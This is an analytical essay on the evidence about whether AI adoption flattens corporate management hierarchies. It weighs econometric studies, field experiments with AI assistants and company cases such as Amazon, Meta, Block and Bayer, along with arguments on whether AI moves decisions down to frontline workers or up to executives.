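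A link between AI and flat hierarchies could arise because flat firms are more likely to adopt AI. They might find it easier to experiment, or have fewer middle managers with a reason to resist AI.

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) provide some indirect support for this in *AI Spillover is Different*, where they tracked AI workers moving between more than 16,000 US companies from 2010 to 2023. Companies became more productive when they hired AI workers from flatter firms, but gained little from hiring those whose previous firms were not flat and did not experiment rapidly. They argue that AI specialists in flat firms work closely with the people who use their systems, and so learn how to fit AI to a business as well as how to build it.

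Wang and colleagues tested whether it matters where a firm's new AI workers came from, not whether flat firms gain more from adopting AI. The firm that hires them may itself be steep. Still, if flat firms are better places to learn to use AI, they probably have more reason to invest in it. Researchers who compared firms at a single moment would then find that flatter firms invest more in AI, even if adopting AI had never led a firm to cut managers.

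Babina and colleagues tested this possibility and found that a firm's hierarchy in 2010 did not predict how much it would invest in AI by 2018. A firm with ten percentage points more junior staff in 2010, and correspondingly fewer senior staff, increased its share of AI workers by 0.02 standard deviations less. The margin of error makes a difference of much more than a tenth of a standard deviation unlikely. Having more employees with doctorates, or with degrees in science and engineering, did predict greater investment.

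That is fairly good evidence that the link between AI and flatter hierarchies does not arise just because flat firms were more likely to adopt AI, at least among large companies before 2019. Babina and colleagues, Ewens and Giroud, and Kharazian and colleagues also measured changes within firms, so a firm that had always been flat would not by itself create the link they found.

### Changes that happen at the same time

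A harder problem is that something else, such as a new chief executive or pressure from competitors, may lead a firm to adopt AI and flatten its hierarchy at about the same time. In their revised version, Ewens and Giroud found that companies facing greater threats in their product markets have flatter hierarchies, as American manufacturers did after the trade agreement with Canada. Competition could therefore account for part of the small effect that they attribute to AI.

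As one check for other explanations, Babina and colleagues controlled for each firm's size, cash, research spending, profit margins, location and industry wages in 2010. These factors explained a good deal of how firms' hierarchies changed, but the estimated effect of AI hardly moved. An overlooked factor would therefore have to be quite unlike all of these to explain the result away. The arrival of a new chief executive in 2014 might be such a factor, because nothing about the firm in 2010 would predict it.

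They also used an instrument, an outside influence on AI investment like those that Bloom and colleagues used for earlier computer systems. It was based on the universities that a firm's employees had attended:

1. Some universities were already strong in AI research before 2010, when businesses had little interest in it. These universities later trained many of the graduates that firms wanted.
2. A firm that already employed many scientists and engineers from those universities had useful connections there, so it could recruit AI graduates more easily when demand took off.
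3. Babina and colleagues used these connections to predict how much each firm would invest in AI, and then checked whether the firms with higher predicted investment became flatter. They did.

The instrument relies on where a firm's engineers had studied by 2010, which a new chief executive or a sudden threat from a competitor in 2014 could not have changed. It also passed the usual test of instrument strength.

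Connections to good universities could raise a firm's junior share even if AI did not reduce the need for managers, because they help the firm recruit all sorts of graduates, most of whom start at the bottom. Babina and colleagues addressed much of this problem by adjusting for connections to top-ranked universities and to those strong in other areas of computer science. The adjustment is incomplete because a university strong in AI may also train more graduates in related subjects such as statistics.

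This remains the best evidence that AI itself made firms flatter, and it concerns predictive systems that large companies built with their own specialists. Kharazian and colleagues had no such instrument for firms' decisions to pay for generative AI. The heavy adopters in their study may have become flatter because of AI, or because they had money to hire junior staff.

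## Management cuts that companies attribute to AI

Studies across firms find at most a modest link between AI and flatter hierarchies, but some chief executives have announced far bigger changes. Their announcements are hard to interpret because AI can lead to management cuts in different ways. Software may have taken over the managers' work, or the company may be cutting jobs early because it expects that to happen. The company may also be cutting managers to help pay for data centres, even if AI does none of their work.

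### Amazon

In a September 2024 memo, which Amazon published, chief executive Andy Jassy told senior leaders to raise the ratio of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) to managers in their organisations by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. He blamed rapid growth for the extra managers and layers, and complained of "pre-meetings for the pre-meetings for the decision meetings". He mentioned generative AI only as one of Amazon's newer investments.

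An organisation with 6,000 individual contributors and 1,000 managers could meet this target by hiring 900 more contributors, dismissing about 130 managers, or turning 114 managers into contributors. None of these changes necessarily removes a layer, although Jassy expected that having fewer managers would. Entrepreneur reported that leaked guidelines for the sales team in Amazon's cloud division recommended pausing the hiring of managers and moving some existing ones into individual contributor jobs with a lower pay range. Amazon had already beaten the target by March 2025, according to Jassy (Fortune, 2025).

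That June, in an email quoted by Fortune (2025), Jassy told employees that he expected efficiency gains from AI to shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years. His prediction made AI a plausible explanation for the roughly 14,000 corporate job cuts that Amazon announced in October. In the announcement, Beth Galetti, the head of human resources, called the cuts a continuation of the company's work to reduce layers. She also argued that AI was helping companies innovate so much faster that Amazon had to be "organized more leanly". Her argument is about keeping up with competitors, and it would hold even if no software had taken over any manager's work.

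Two days later Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", according to Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025). He again blamed the layers that build up when a company grows fast. In January 2026 Galetti announced about 16,000 more job cuts, saying that some teams had not finished reorganising in October. She did not mention AI as a reason in her message, published by Amazon (2026). In December the company confirmed another round of fewer than 1,000 cuts, according to *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units* (Betz, 2026). It again denied that AI was behind them, according to *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame* (Grace L., 2026).

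A filing with Washington State partly shows which jobs were cut in early 2026. GeekWire reported that software developers were the largest group among the 2,198 people affected, and that many engineering managers and programme managers also lost their jobs. Cutting developers and managers in the same proportion makes a company smaller without making it flatter. If AI did play a part, the filing is at least as consistent with AI replacing programmers as with AI replacing managers.

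Amazon has a reason to deny that AI replaced workers, since blaming AI for layoffs would alarm the remaining staff. But it also sells AI services, and could advertise them by claiming that they had replaced its own managers. CEO Andy Jassy's explanation is fairly believable because he gave the same one a year earlier, when he had no layoffs of this size to defend.

### Meta

Meta began removing managers before generative AI was in wide use. In February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT appeared, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that the company was "removing some layers of middle management to make decisions faster". He mentioned AI tools in the same sentence, but as a way to make engineers more productive (Fortune, 2023). Meta asked many managers and directors to become individual contributors or leave. *Update on Meta's year of efficiency*, Zuckerberg's message to employees,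 gave the wider programme's two goals as making Meta a better technology company and improving its finances "in a difficult environment".

The second round was much more closely connected with AI. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (Reuters, 2026) describes Project OT, short for Organization Transformation, a plan that Zuckerberg and his senior executives drew up in January 2026. AI agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and small groups of people would supervise the agents. Executives explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60%, in two waves in May and November. Some teams would have less specialised roles and a flatter chain of command, according to *Mark Zuckerberg tenía un ambicioso plan para reemplazar al personal de Meta* (Ortiz, 2026).

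On 20 May Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its staff. The night before, Zuckerberg had called off planning for another round of cuts in November. Reuters could not establish why. By then employees were in revolt, and some investors were questioning the company's spending on AI. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, reported that Meta's own data also showed AI agents had produced far more code but few additional features.

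These internal documents are better evidence of motive than anything Amazon or Meta told investors, because executives wrote them to plan the cuts rather than to justify them. They show that Meta's leaders wanted AI to replace a large amount of human work, but not that it had done so by May, and the data on features suggest that it mostly had not. Meta confirmed the project and described it as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move people into priority areas, such as producing training data for AI.

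Meta's May cuts fell disproportionately on managers, according to *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026), which gives no figure. Meta also moved about 7,000 employees into a new division, Applied AI, including some former managers who had become individual contributors. In April, *The megamanager era* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that an engineering unit in Applied AI had 50 employees per manager. At that ratio throughout, a division of 7,000 would need about 144 managers in three layers, compared with 778 in four layers at ten employees per manager.

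By September Meta was asking some individual contributors in Applied AI whether they wanted to manage people again. Tronco cites a *Business Insider* report based on four people familiar with the matter, and the number of managers involved is unknown. The moves were voluntary and part of a wider reorganisation. They suggest that 50 people per manager was too many for at least some of these teams, but returning to 25 would still leave the division much flatter than most.

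### Block and Bayer

Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, has made the most direct case that AI can replace middle managers. The argument, as AI Directory summarises it from a *Financial Times* analysis, is that middle managers spend much of their time breaking big goals into smaller tasks and passing information up and down. AI can read internal figures and customer feedback directly, so executives could skip some of the layers in between. The 1958 forecast about computers rested on similar reasoning.

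In February 2026 Dorsey announced that Block would cut its workforce by nearly half, from more than 10,000 people to just under 6,000, and gave AI tools as the reason. He attributed the cuts to AI much more clearly than Amazon or Meta did. But a cut on this scale removes programmers and support staff as well as managers, so it is weak evidence for the claim about relaying information. Block would have to show that managers made up a smaller share of its staff afterwards, and that software had taken over relaying the information that the departed managers used to pass on. The *Financial Times* analysis found that companies were mostly using AI for small, well-defined tasks, which can slow the hiring of junior staff but had not yet replaced large numbers of managers.

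The German drug and chemicals company Bayer has made deeper cuts to management for reasons other than AI. Its chief executive, Bill Anderson, wanted to replace bureaucracy with small teams that run themselves, an approach Bayer calls "dynamic shared ownership". By October 2026 Bayer had cut more than 70% of its middle managers and given power to 5,000 such teams, according to The Business Index's *Bayer Cut 11,500 Managers and Learned Freedom Doesn't Make People Decisive* (2026).

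Bayer removed most of its middle managers without attributing the cuts to AI, so the size of a cut is weak evidence of its cause. If Bayer later has to rebuild its management layers while companies that rely heavily on AI keep operating with fewer, that would be some evidence that AI makes the difference. The Business Index's title suggests that giving teams more power has not yet been enough to make Bayer's employees decisive.

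### Gartner's forecast

In October 2024 the research firm Gartner predicted that by the end of 2026, a fifth of organisations would have used AI to flatten their structures, eliminating more than half of their middle management positions.

Other writers have softened the prediction when repeating it. Lichtenberg, for example, writes that one in five businesses plan to use AI to streamline layers. A company with only a plan would count under that wording, but under Gartner's it must have removed most of its middle managers.

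Gartner's original statement is still hard to test because it doesn't specify who counts as a middle manager, whether a firm of 30 people counts as much as one of 300,000, or how much AI must contribute. Bayer has made deep enough cuts to qualify, but did not use AI to make them. Amazon gave AI as one of its reasons, but a 15% higher ratio of individual contributors to managers means only about 13% fewer managers if the number of individual contributors stays the same.

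For a proper test, researchers would have to count the middle managers at each organisation in a representative sample, in late 2024 and again at the end of 2026, and then find out what happened to the work of the managers who were gone. Online career profiles could supply the counts but wouldn't explain why the numbers changed.

The forecast can be roughly checked without knowing why companies cut managers. If a fifth of organisations, of average size, cut more than half of their middle managers and the rest changed nothing, the total number of middle managers would fall by more than 10% in two years. The study of firms paying for generative AI found no such fall among adopters. Unless companies cut an extraordinary number of middle managers in the last weeks of 2026, the forecast will almost certainly be wrong.

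### Surveys of layers and spans

In an article about AI agents, Goldman cites the Korn Ferry survey, in which about 41% of professionals reported trimmed management layers. But most employees probably wouldn't know why their company removed a layer, and some may not know whether it removed one. If an employee's manager leaves and the employee starts reporting to that manager's boss, the employee might think a layer has been cut when the company considers the job vacant.

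The figure is also hard to interpret without an earlier one to compare it with. A survey during the downsizing of the 1980s and early 1990s might have produced a similar percentage. A more informative survey would ask people whose manager's job was eliminated whether another manager, the team, software or nobody now does that work.

According to Lichtenberg, the average American manager now has 12 direct reports, nearly double the number in 2013, when the polling company Gallup began measuring spans of control. Lichtenberg credits the data to Gallup and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and presents AI as both "the cause and justification" of the change. But generative AI came into wide use nine years into this period, and the two figures don't show how much of the increase came afterwards.

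A few managers with very large teams can also raise the average well above what most managers have. If nine managers have eight reports each and a tenth has 50, the average is about 12. A typical span of 12 is hard to reconcile with the *Financial Times* analysis, which counts roughly 21 million managers in the United States. With about 160 million people employed, that is fewer than eight workers per manager. Many people with the title of manager may supervise nobody, or Gallup may be counting a narrower group.

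### Other reasons for the cuts

Over-hiring is the best-supported alternative explanation to AI at Amazon, where Jassy gave it as the reason both before and after the large layoffs. Axios notes that technology companies hired heavily coming out of the pandemic and that the effects lingered in 2025. Higher interest rates gave companies another reason to save money from 2022, which may be part of what Zuckerberg meant by a difficult environment. Interest rates are a weaker explanation for why very profitable companies were still cutting management layers in 2026.

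The cost of AI itself is a more plausible reason for the later cuts. Meta argued that flatter structures would help offset its AI investments, according to Tronco, and described Project OT as partly an effort to cut costs. Galetti wrote of "shifting resources" to Amazon's biggest bets, and Michigan Public's *Amazon lays off thousands of corporate workers* (2025) linked the cuts to the company's heavy spending on AI.

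Amazon could have afforded to keep these employees. If each of the 14,000 jobs cost $250,000 a year, cutting them would save $3.5 billion. Amazon earned $17.4 billion in operating income in the quarter before the announcement, according to CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying 'A Lot Of Nvidia,' AI Chip Innovation*. At that rate, the saving would be about 5% of annual operating income. So Jassy may have been right that the cuts were not mainly financial, though even a company with plenty of money may want to spend less on salaries and more on computers.

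Executives may also cut managers to impress investors. Meta's shares rose sharply on the evening Zuckerberg announced the 2023 flattening. Meta also reported its results that evening, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise was due to the flattening, but other chief executives could easily have concluded that investors like it. Attributing the cuts to AI may impress investors even more, because it suggests that the company is ahead of its rivals, while blaming over-hiring means admitting a mistake.

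Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, cut roughly 20% of its staff in 2026 while reporting record revenue. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the "vast majority" of those cut were "measurers". Goldman reports that Prince used the term for middle managers, lawyers, finance staff and internal auditors. These jobs are very different, so the cuts may not reflect a single judgement about what AI can do, and it is unclear from the label how many managers left.

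### Whether AI makes the cuts last

A company may cut managers for reasons unrelated to AI, such as earlier over-hiring, and then find that AI lets it manage without replacing them. Lichtenberg gives a version of this argument, in which software drafts messages, coordinates schedules and flags performance problems. A well-supported manager with 12 direct reports might then do better than one with six who is overloaded with paperwork.

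The size of this effect depends on how managers spend their time. Andy Williamson, who runs ONLC Training, told Goldman that a mid-level manager can spend about a third of the week in meetings, mostly to keep people in sync. If AI removed that third, and the rest of the manager's work grew in proportion to the number of reports, a manager with ten reports could manage 15. That would be enough to support a cut like Amazon's. To go from ten reports to 50, as in Meta's engineering unit, a manager would have to spend 80% less time on each person.

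There is some evidence that companies have cut further than AI can currently support. In a Gartner survey that Lichtenberg cites, 75% of human resources leaders thought managers were already overwhelmed. Klaric (2026) reports in *The Pulse* that some teams at Meta lost 30% to 40% of their people in 2026 and struggled with their workloads, and also describes a series of embarrassing outages. But Meta had moved many engineers to producing training data at about the same time, so the loss of managers may have had little to do with either problem.

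Whether companies rehire managers would be a clearer sign. If AI has made managers unnecessary, companies that cut them should be able to grow again without adding many back. Meta's request in Applied AI counts slightly against this. Amazon was still cutting as of December 2026, so it had not yet been through a comparable test.

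## Whether AI lets frontline workers decide more

When a company cuts managers, someone still has to solve the problems those managers used to handle. AI could let frontline workers solve more of them on their own. A worker with an AI assistant can look up answers she would otherwise have to ask for, so she refers fewer problems to her manager and needs less help from colleagues. The theory of escalation predicts that her manager can then supervise more people.

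A frontline worker who gets information from AI may still not be allowed to make more decisions. Suppose a customer returns a broken kettle after 40 days, and only the shop manager may approve replacements after 30. A salesperson who doesn't know the rule can ask an AI assistant instead of the manager, but she still needs the manager's approval to replace the kettle.

Capability is the ability to do a task well, and discretion is the freedom to choose how to do it or what the outcome should be. AI can raise a worker's capability directly, but it raises her discretion only if her employer grants her new decision rights or if she already had rights that she knew too little to use. In the second case, her real authority grows without any change in her formal authority.

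### Support staff and requests for a manager

The best evidence on escalation comes from customer service. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small US businesses. An assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. Staff could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

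The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Only two people ran the training, and managers avoided sending a whole team at once because customers would have had to wait. In the average team, the share of staff with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to about 70% in January 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare how workers' results changed after they got the assistant with the results of coworkers still waiting for it. Managers chose who went first, which could have biased the comparison, but the gains were similar among 22 workers the company had picked at random for an earlier pilot.

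Staff with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth became no more productive and did slightly worse on quality. Staff with two months' experience and the assistant performed as well as staff with more than six months' experience without it.

After the assistant arrived, the share of chats in which customers asked to speak to a manager fell from about 6% to roughly 4.5%. The fall appears to have been largest among less skilled and newer staff, though these estimates are imprecise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on how many chats actually went to a manager, or on how often staff asked their managers for help. Customers could be asking for a manager less often because workers write more fluently and so seem more competent, even if they need as much help as before.

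The fall in requests per chat also overstates how much time managers would save, because each worker now handles about 15% more chats per hour. A worker who used to receive 6 requests in 100 chats would now receive about 5.2 in 115 chats, or 14% fewer. If a manager spent half her time on such requests and half on coaching, she could supervise about 7% more people, which would hardly justify removing a layer of management.

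The results by type of problem fit Garicano's theory, in which workers learn to solve common problems and pass on rarer ones. Chats about the most common topics became about 10% shorter, and those about moderately rare topics became 14% shorter. Staff already knew how to reset a password, but few had much practice with, say, deducting child support from an employee's wages. Chats about the rarest topics became 11% shorter, perhaps because the AI had seen fewer examples too.

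None of this shows that staff gained the authority to make new decisions. They decided what to write to customers before the company introduced the assistant, and they still did afterwards. The study does not cover whether the company changed what staff could offer a customer, such as a refund.

Alibaba gave a similar assistant to randomly chosen members of its chat staff. According to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), they finished chats faster and got better ratings from customers, and service quality improved more among staff who had been rated poorly before. Alibaba also left the final decision about each message to its staff, so this experiment likewise shows workers getting better at making decisions they already had the right to make.

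### When advice becomes a script

Staff at the software company were free to ignore the assistant's suggestions, and they usually did. They followed 38% of suggestions on average, and the middle half of staff followed between 23% and 50%.

Staff followed more of the AI's suggestions over time. Those with more than a year's experience were more sceptical at first, but within five months they were following suggestions as often as newer colleagues. The most skilled staff increased their use just as quickly, even though it did not make them more productive and slightly reduced the quality of their work, so the increase may not mean that staff had learned the advice was good. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that adequate AI replies may tempt the most skilled staff to stop writing better ones themselves.

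Pay could add to the pressure. Managers estimated that bonuses, mostly for speed and for solving customers' problems, made up 20% to 40% of a typical worker's pay. They also said that companies commonly raise their targets when too many people meet them. If a company set its targets according to what staff can do with AI, a worker who used her right to ignore the assistant and wrote her own replies might lose part of her bonus.

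The assistant also spread the company's idea of good work. Its developers trained it on past chats, labelled to show which had gone well and which staff the company considered top performers. They then trained it to prioritize replies that showed empathy and pointed to the right documents. Managers had coached workers once a week and could review only a few of their chats, whereas the assistant could offer advice during most of them.

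After getting the assistant, less skilled staff began to write more like their most skilled colleagues. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, the similarity between the two groups' writing rose from 0.55 to 0.61. The change is modest, and a shift in what customers asked about could explain some of it.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a novice who accepts a suggestion because she doesn't know better has formal authority over the message but little real authority. Some of the real authority belongs to whoever chose the examples the AI learned from. The novice may still be better off, even without more say in her work. Customers were politer to staff who had the assistant, and new staff seemed less likely to quit.

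#### Whether staff learn less when they ask less

If juniors take fewer problems to their managers, they may learn less from them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether staff were learning or just relying on the software by looking at how fast they worked when it broke down. During breakdowns, staff who had used it for three months were clearly faster than before they got it, while those who had used it for only a month were not much faster. Only staff who had followed the software's advice closely from the start showed this improvement.

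That is good evidence that people can learn from an AI assistant, although breakdowns were rare and the researchers could measure only how long chats lasted, not whether staff solved the problem. Speed also doesn't measure some of what a junior employee learns from a manager, such as when the company will make an exception, which she would need to know if the company later let her make exceptions herself.

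### Working with fewer people

AI may also reduce the need for coordination, which takes up much of a manager's time. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) studied this by following 187,489 developers of open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. They worked on GitHub, the website where most of this software is written. In June 2022, GitHub started selling Copilot, its coding assistant, to the public and gave it free to people who ran the most important projects.

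GitHub chose those projects using a ranking and a cut-off. Developers just on either side of the cut-off were probably very similar, except that one group could use Copilot for free. They could not easily have manipulated their position, because GitHub did not reveal how it calculated the ranking. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two groups to separate the effect of access from any effect of keener developers being more likely to use AI.

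The study counted writing and submitting code as coding. Project management included assigning problems to people, planning the project and reviewing code that others had submitted. On average, coding made up 44% of the leading developers' activity and project management 37%. Developers with free access to the AI tool shifted from project management to coding, worked more on their own and tried more new projects. The shift was larger among less able developers.

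MIT's Sloan business school puts the fall in project management at 24.9%. The researchers measured project management as a share of each developer's activity, so the share could fall simply because developers wrote more code. But their total activity would have had to rise by a third to explain the whole fall. The effects were strongest in the first year, Manuel Hoffmann said in GitHub's *Inside the research*.

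Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that AI could flatten company hierarchies. That is plausible if projects now need less management. But if other people have picked up the management work, or nobody is doing it, a company that removed its managers would soon notice the gap. Two of the five authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot, but the secret ranking makes the main comparison fairly convincing.

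This study is weaker evidence about who decides, because its developers were already in charge of their projects and so are more like managers than frontline workers. Someone without permission to change a project has to submit code and wait for one of them to accept it. Copilot can help her write the code, but she still needs their approval. When the people in charge spend less of their time on project management, they also spend less of it exercising authority over others.

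In October 2024, Hoffmann and colleagues described work done without other people as "autonomous", which could cause confusion because a person can work alone all day on tasks that someone else chose. By April 2025 they had changed the word to "independent", which is clearer.

#### One person with AI against a team of two

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI can stand in for a colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble (791 in the version published later) to work on real product-development problems alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI performed as well as pairs without it.

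If that held in everyday work, two employees who used to develop one idea together could each develop one alone. They would spend less time coordinating, and their manager might have fewer disagreements to settle. But the experiment compared people's performance on a task and did not test whether anyone gained the right to launch a product. If the same executives still chose which ideas to fund, the executives would have twice as many to choose from, and the employees would have no more say than before.

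The experiment also compared individuals with pairs of colleagues, not with pairs of a worker and their boss. It therefore supports the idea that AI makes teams smaller more than the idea that it removes layers of management.

#### Email and meetings

In the largest of these experiments, AI changed little beyond what workers could change by themselves. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can summarise emails and meetings and draft documents.

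Before the experiment, workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut that by 1.3 hours, or about 11%. For people who used it in at least half of the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours. They replied to about as many email conversations as before.

Time in meetings did not change, although workers used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper, suggests that good summaries may make meetings more useful, so people move more of their work into them. Dillon and colleagues think a more likely explanation is that people can change how they handle email on their own but need others to agree before they shorten or cancel a meeting. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. Meeting time didn't fall among workers with more such colleagues either, but even in that group, an average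 of only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot.

Workers also did not complete more documents as the main author, which Dillon and colleagues take as a sign that the workers had not taken on new responsibilities. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Microsoft, which presumably wanted to find a larger effect. That makes these negative results easier to believe.

Faster email does not necessarily give workers more autonomy. Bloom and colleagues' model predicts that easier communication can lead workers to pass more problems to their managers. Dillon and colleagues could not see what the emails were about, so they could not rule out that workers spent some of the time saved asking managers questions.

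### What employers chose to do with the tools

In these field studies, employers or researchers gave workers a tool but left their jobs mostly unchanged, so the studies were unlikely to find workers gaining authority to make new decisions. Case studies can show what happens when companies design jobs around AI. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) covers more than 20 companies, some under invented names, that an MIT group studied between 2023 and 2025. In most of these companies, workers who used AI did less of a task themselves and spent more time supervising the software that did it.

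The table shows how this could affect discretion. Its last column is inferred from how each tool works, because Armstrong and Shah did not measure discretion. For Gamma and Epsilon, the table describes how the companies intended the tools to work.

| Company | Before AI | With AI | Likely effect on discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau, a retailer | Shop staff asked a manager or specialist when they could not answer a customer | An app answers from company data | Staff need less help, but gain no new rights |
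| Gamma, a property company | Brokers asked a technical team for market figures | Brokers question the data in ordinary language | Brokers can test their own ideas without waiting for another team |
| Mass General Brigham, a hospital group | Doctors and nurses wrote replies to patients | They edit a draft | They keep the final say, but start from the software's wording |
| Epsilon, an insurer | Field staff searched manuals and assessed risks | They review information and assessments that AI has prepared | They may have less influence on the first judgement |
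| Zeta, a technology company | Customers wrote in with questions | AI sorts the questions and another program sends a fixed reply | Staff do not choose the wording of these replies |

Tau and Zeta used similar technology for customer questions but differed in who answered them. Tau gave its staff information and let them answer customers themselves. Zeta wanted everyone with the same kind of question to get an identical answer and could not predict what a language model would write, so it used standard replies. This made the service more reliable, but whoever writes a standard reply now decides the answer for every customer who receives it.

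Companies also differed in how much freedom they gave workers to find their own uses for AI. Lambda, a large insurer, gave thousands of employees a general chatbot after a ten-minute tutorial and let them work out what to do with it. This gave them some discretion over how they did their jobs, but the company kept control over bigger changes. Its AI team received more than 300 proposals in 2023, and about 30 became working applications.

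Whether AI lets workers decide more also depends on their expertise. Bristol Myers Squibb, a drug company, used AI to draft parts of its applications for regulatory approval. An experienced employee could tell whether a draft was right, but a novice would still have needed human experts to check it. If a company let both employees use the drafts freely, only the experienced one could do so safely. She would gain more real authority because she would need to consult fewer colleagues, while the novice would depend on the software instead of on colleagues.

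One financial company told the researchers it worried about teams collaborating less as people used AI more. Armstrong and Shah suggest that asking colleagues for information, though slow, also helps people learn and understand one another's work. A worker who no longer has to ask may finish sooner but know less about whom to trust when a harder problem arises.

Shop staff at Tau also began telling the app about their insecurities and problems in their teams, which gave managers information that staff might never have volunteered. So the app could leave managers with fewer questions to answer and more knowledge of their staff.

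Armstrong and Shah conclude that the effect of AI on jobs depends largely on employers. Their cases support this, but many of the people they interviewed were managers, who may consider a tool helpful even when their staff find it restrictive. The researchers also found no significant changes in how these companies structured work. The cases therefore show how AI can change workers' discretion within their jobs, but they do not show that companies have moved decisions down the hierarchy.

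### Workers who direct AI agents

AI agents can make a frontline worker's job more like a manager's. The worker gives the software a goal, checks what it does and deals with the cases it cannot handle. Some customer-service workers who used to talk to customers now oversee a bot that does. Armstrong and Shah compare this with the work of pilots and control-room operators, who have long supervised automated systems.

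Among people who supervise automated systems, those who run nuclear plants usually have interesting, well-paid work, while those who watch over factory machines often earn less. Older office automation followed fixed steps, so its supervisor mainly dealt with failures. An AI agent can choose between several ways of reaching a goal, and its supervisor has to judge whether it chose well. The job therefore involves more judgement, provided that the company gives her time to exercise it and lets her overrule the software.

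AI can give frontline workers more work to direct without giving them more authority to make decisions. Suppose a clerk may give refunds of up to $50, and her employer puts her in charge of ten AI agents with the same limit. She is now responsible for many more refunds, but she still has to ask her manager about one for $60. If head office writes the agents' instructions, she may have less say than when she handled every case herself. If she writes them, she can decide how the agents treat a whole class of customers, but only within the $50 limit.

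A clerk in charge of AI agents does not become a manager in the usual sense, because she has no say over anybody's hiring or pay. A company could put every clerk in charge of ten agents without changing the number of layers in its hierarchy.

Armstrong and Shah regard the agents they saw in these companies as a small step beyond older office automation. But the companies only began to discuss agents near the end of the research, and agents have become much more capable since, so their assessment is a poor guide to what companies could do with agents now.

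Agents could still lead a company to delegate more. If they gave the clerk reliable information about each customer and kept a record of every refund, her employer could raise her limit to $200 with less risk. To find out whether companies are doing this, researchers would need to compare workers' approval limits before and after agents arrive, and check who can change the agents' instructions.

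## Whether AI moves decisions to the top

AI could centralise decisions by showing senior managers more of what happens below them. A record of every refund, for example, might persuade a company to raise its clerks' refund limit, but it would also let head office review the refunds and overrule those it disliked without going through the clerks' managers. AI could also take over supervising workers, or let a few people at head office write instructions that settle thousands of cases in advance.

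### What senior managers can see

Jack Dorsey argued for replacing Block's middle managers on the grounds that executives could get their information from AI instead. This could also change who makes decisions. If a product is late, an executive can use an AI that reads the company's emails, meeting transcripts and project records to find out what went wrong. She can then call the engineer responsible without going through the managers in between.

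Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, was among those who argued in October 2026 that such systems let senior managers see what is happening and intervene without intermediaries. Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018) had already warned in *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* that centralising information makes it easier to centralise authority. Executives would gain what Aghion and Tirole call real authority without any change in the company's rules.

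Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model this argument in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They start from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 claim that no central planner could gather all the local knowledge an economy depends on. Their example is a chain of cafés with a headquarters and two local managers, who can each work to learn what their neighbourhood likes. A manager who owns her café can threaten to run it alone, so she keeps more of what her effort earns and has more reason to make that effort. But headquarters can make her effort more valuable by coordinating the cafés.

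Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α the share of that value she could obtain without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to produce more if:

λ > 1 + 3α

Coordination has to raise the value of her effort by more than 60% if she could get 20% of the value alone, but any gain from coordination is enough if she could get nothing alone.

Local knowledge reverses the result. If only the manager knows what her customers want, headquarters can't make good use of her café without her, so it is better for her to own it. AI removes this advantage if it turns her knowledge into data that headquarters can copy. For instance, only a shopkeeper might once have known that a customer kept buying peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts can now find such patterns in sales records. AI also lets headquarters process far more of this information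 than any person could. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms and less autonomy for local managers.

The usual reply is that these systems can use only what somebody has logged. Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work?* quotes Hayek on knowledge that "by its nature cannot enter into statistics". A café manager may have heard from her best cook, while they were closing up, that the cook is about to resign. Staff who know that head office can search their messages may also put less in writing, or write what they think head office wants to read. The records could then get worse as executives come to rely on them.

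Another objection, from Goldfarb in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, is that much of the hard-to-copy knowledge is at headquarters. A franchise's head office knows about marketing and supply chains, while a manual already sets out many of the local decisions. AI could give a restaurant owner demand forecasts and stock planning that used to require a large company. This argument is convincing for independent businesses, which can act on a forecast as they like, but an employed shop manager could get the same forecast and still need permission to change her order.

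Executives also have limited time. If a division makes 1,000 decisions a week and each takes five minutes to review, reviewing them all would take 83 hours. An executive who asks AI to pick out the 50 most important needs about four hours, but she leaves the other 950 to the people below her and gives some of her influence to whoever defined "important".

So far this is more argument than evidence. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider the early evidence largely consistent with their predictions, but much of it is about industries becoming more concentrated and about older information technology. None of these writers measured whether executives who can put questions to such a system then make more of the decisions.

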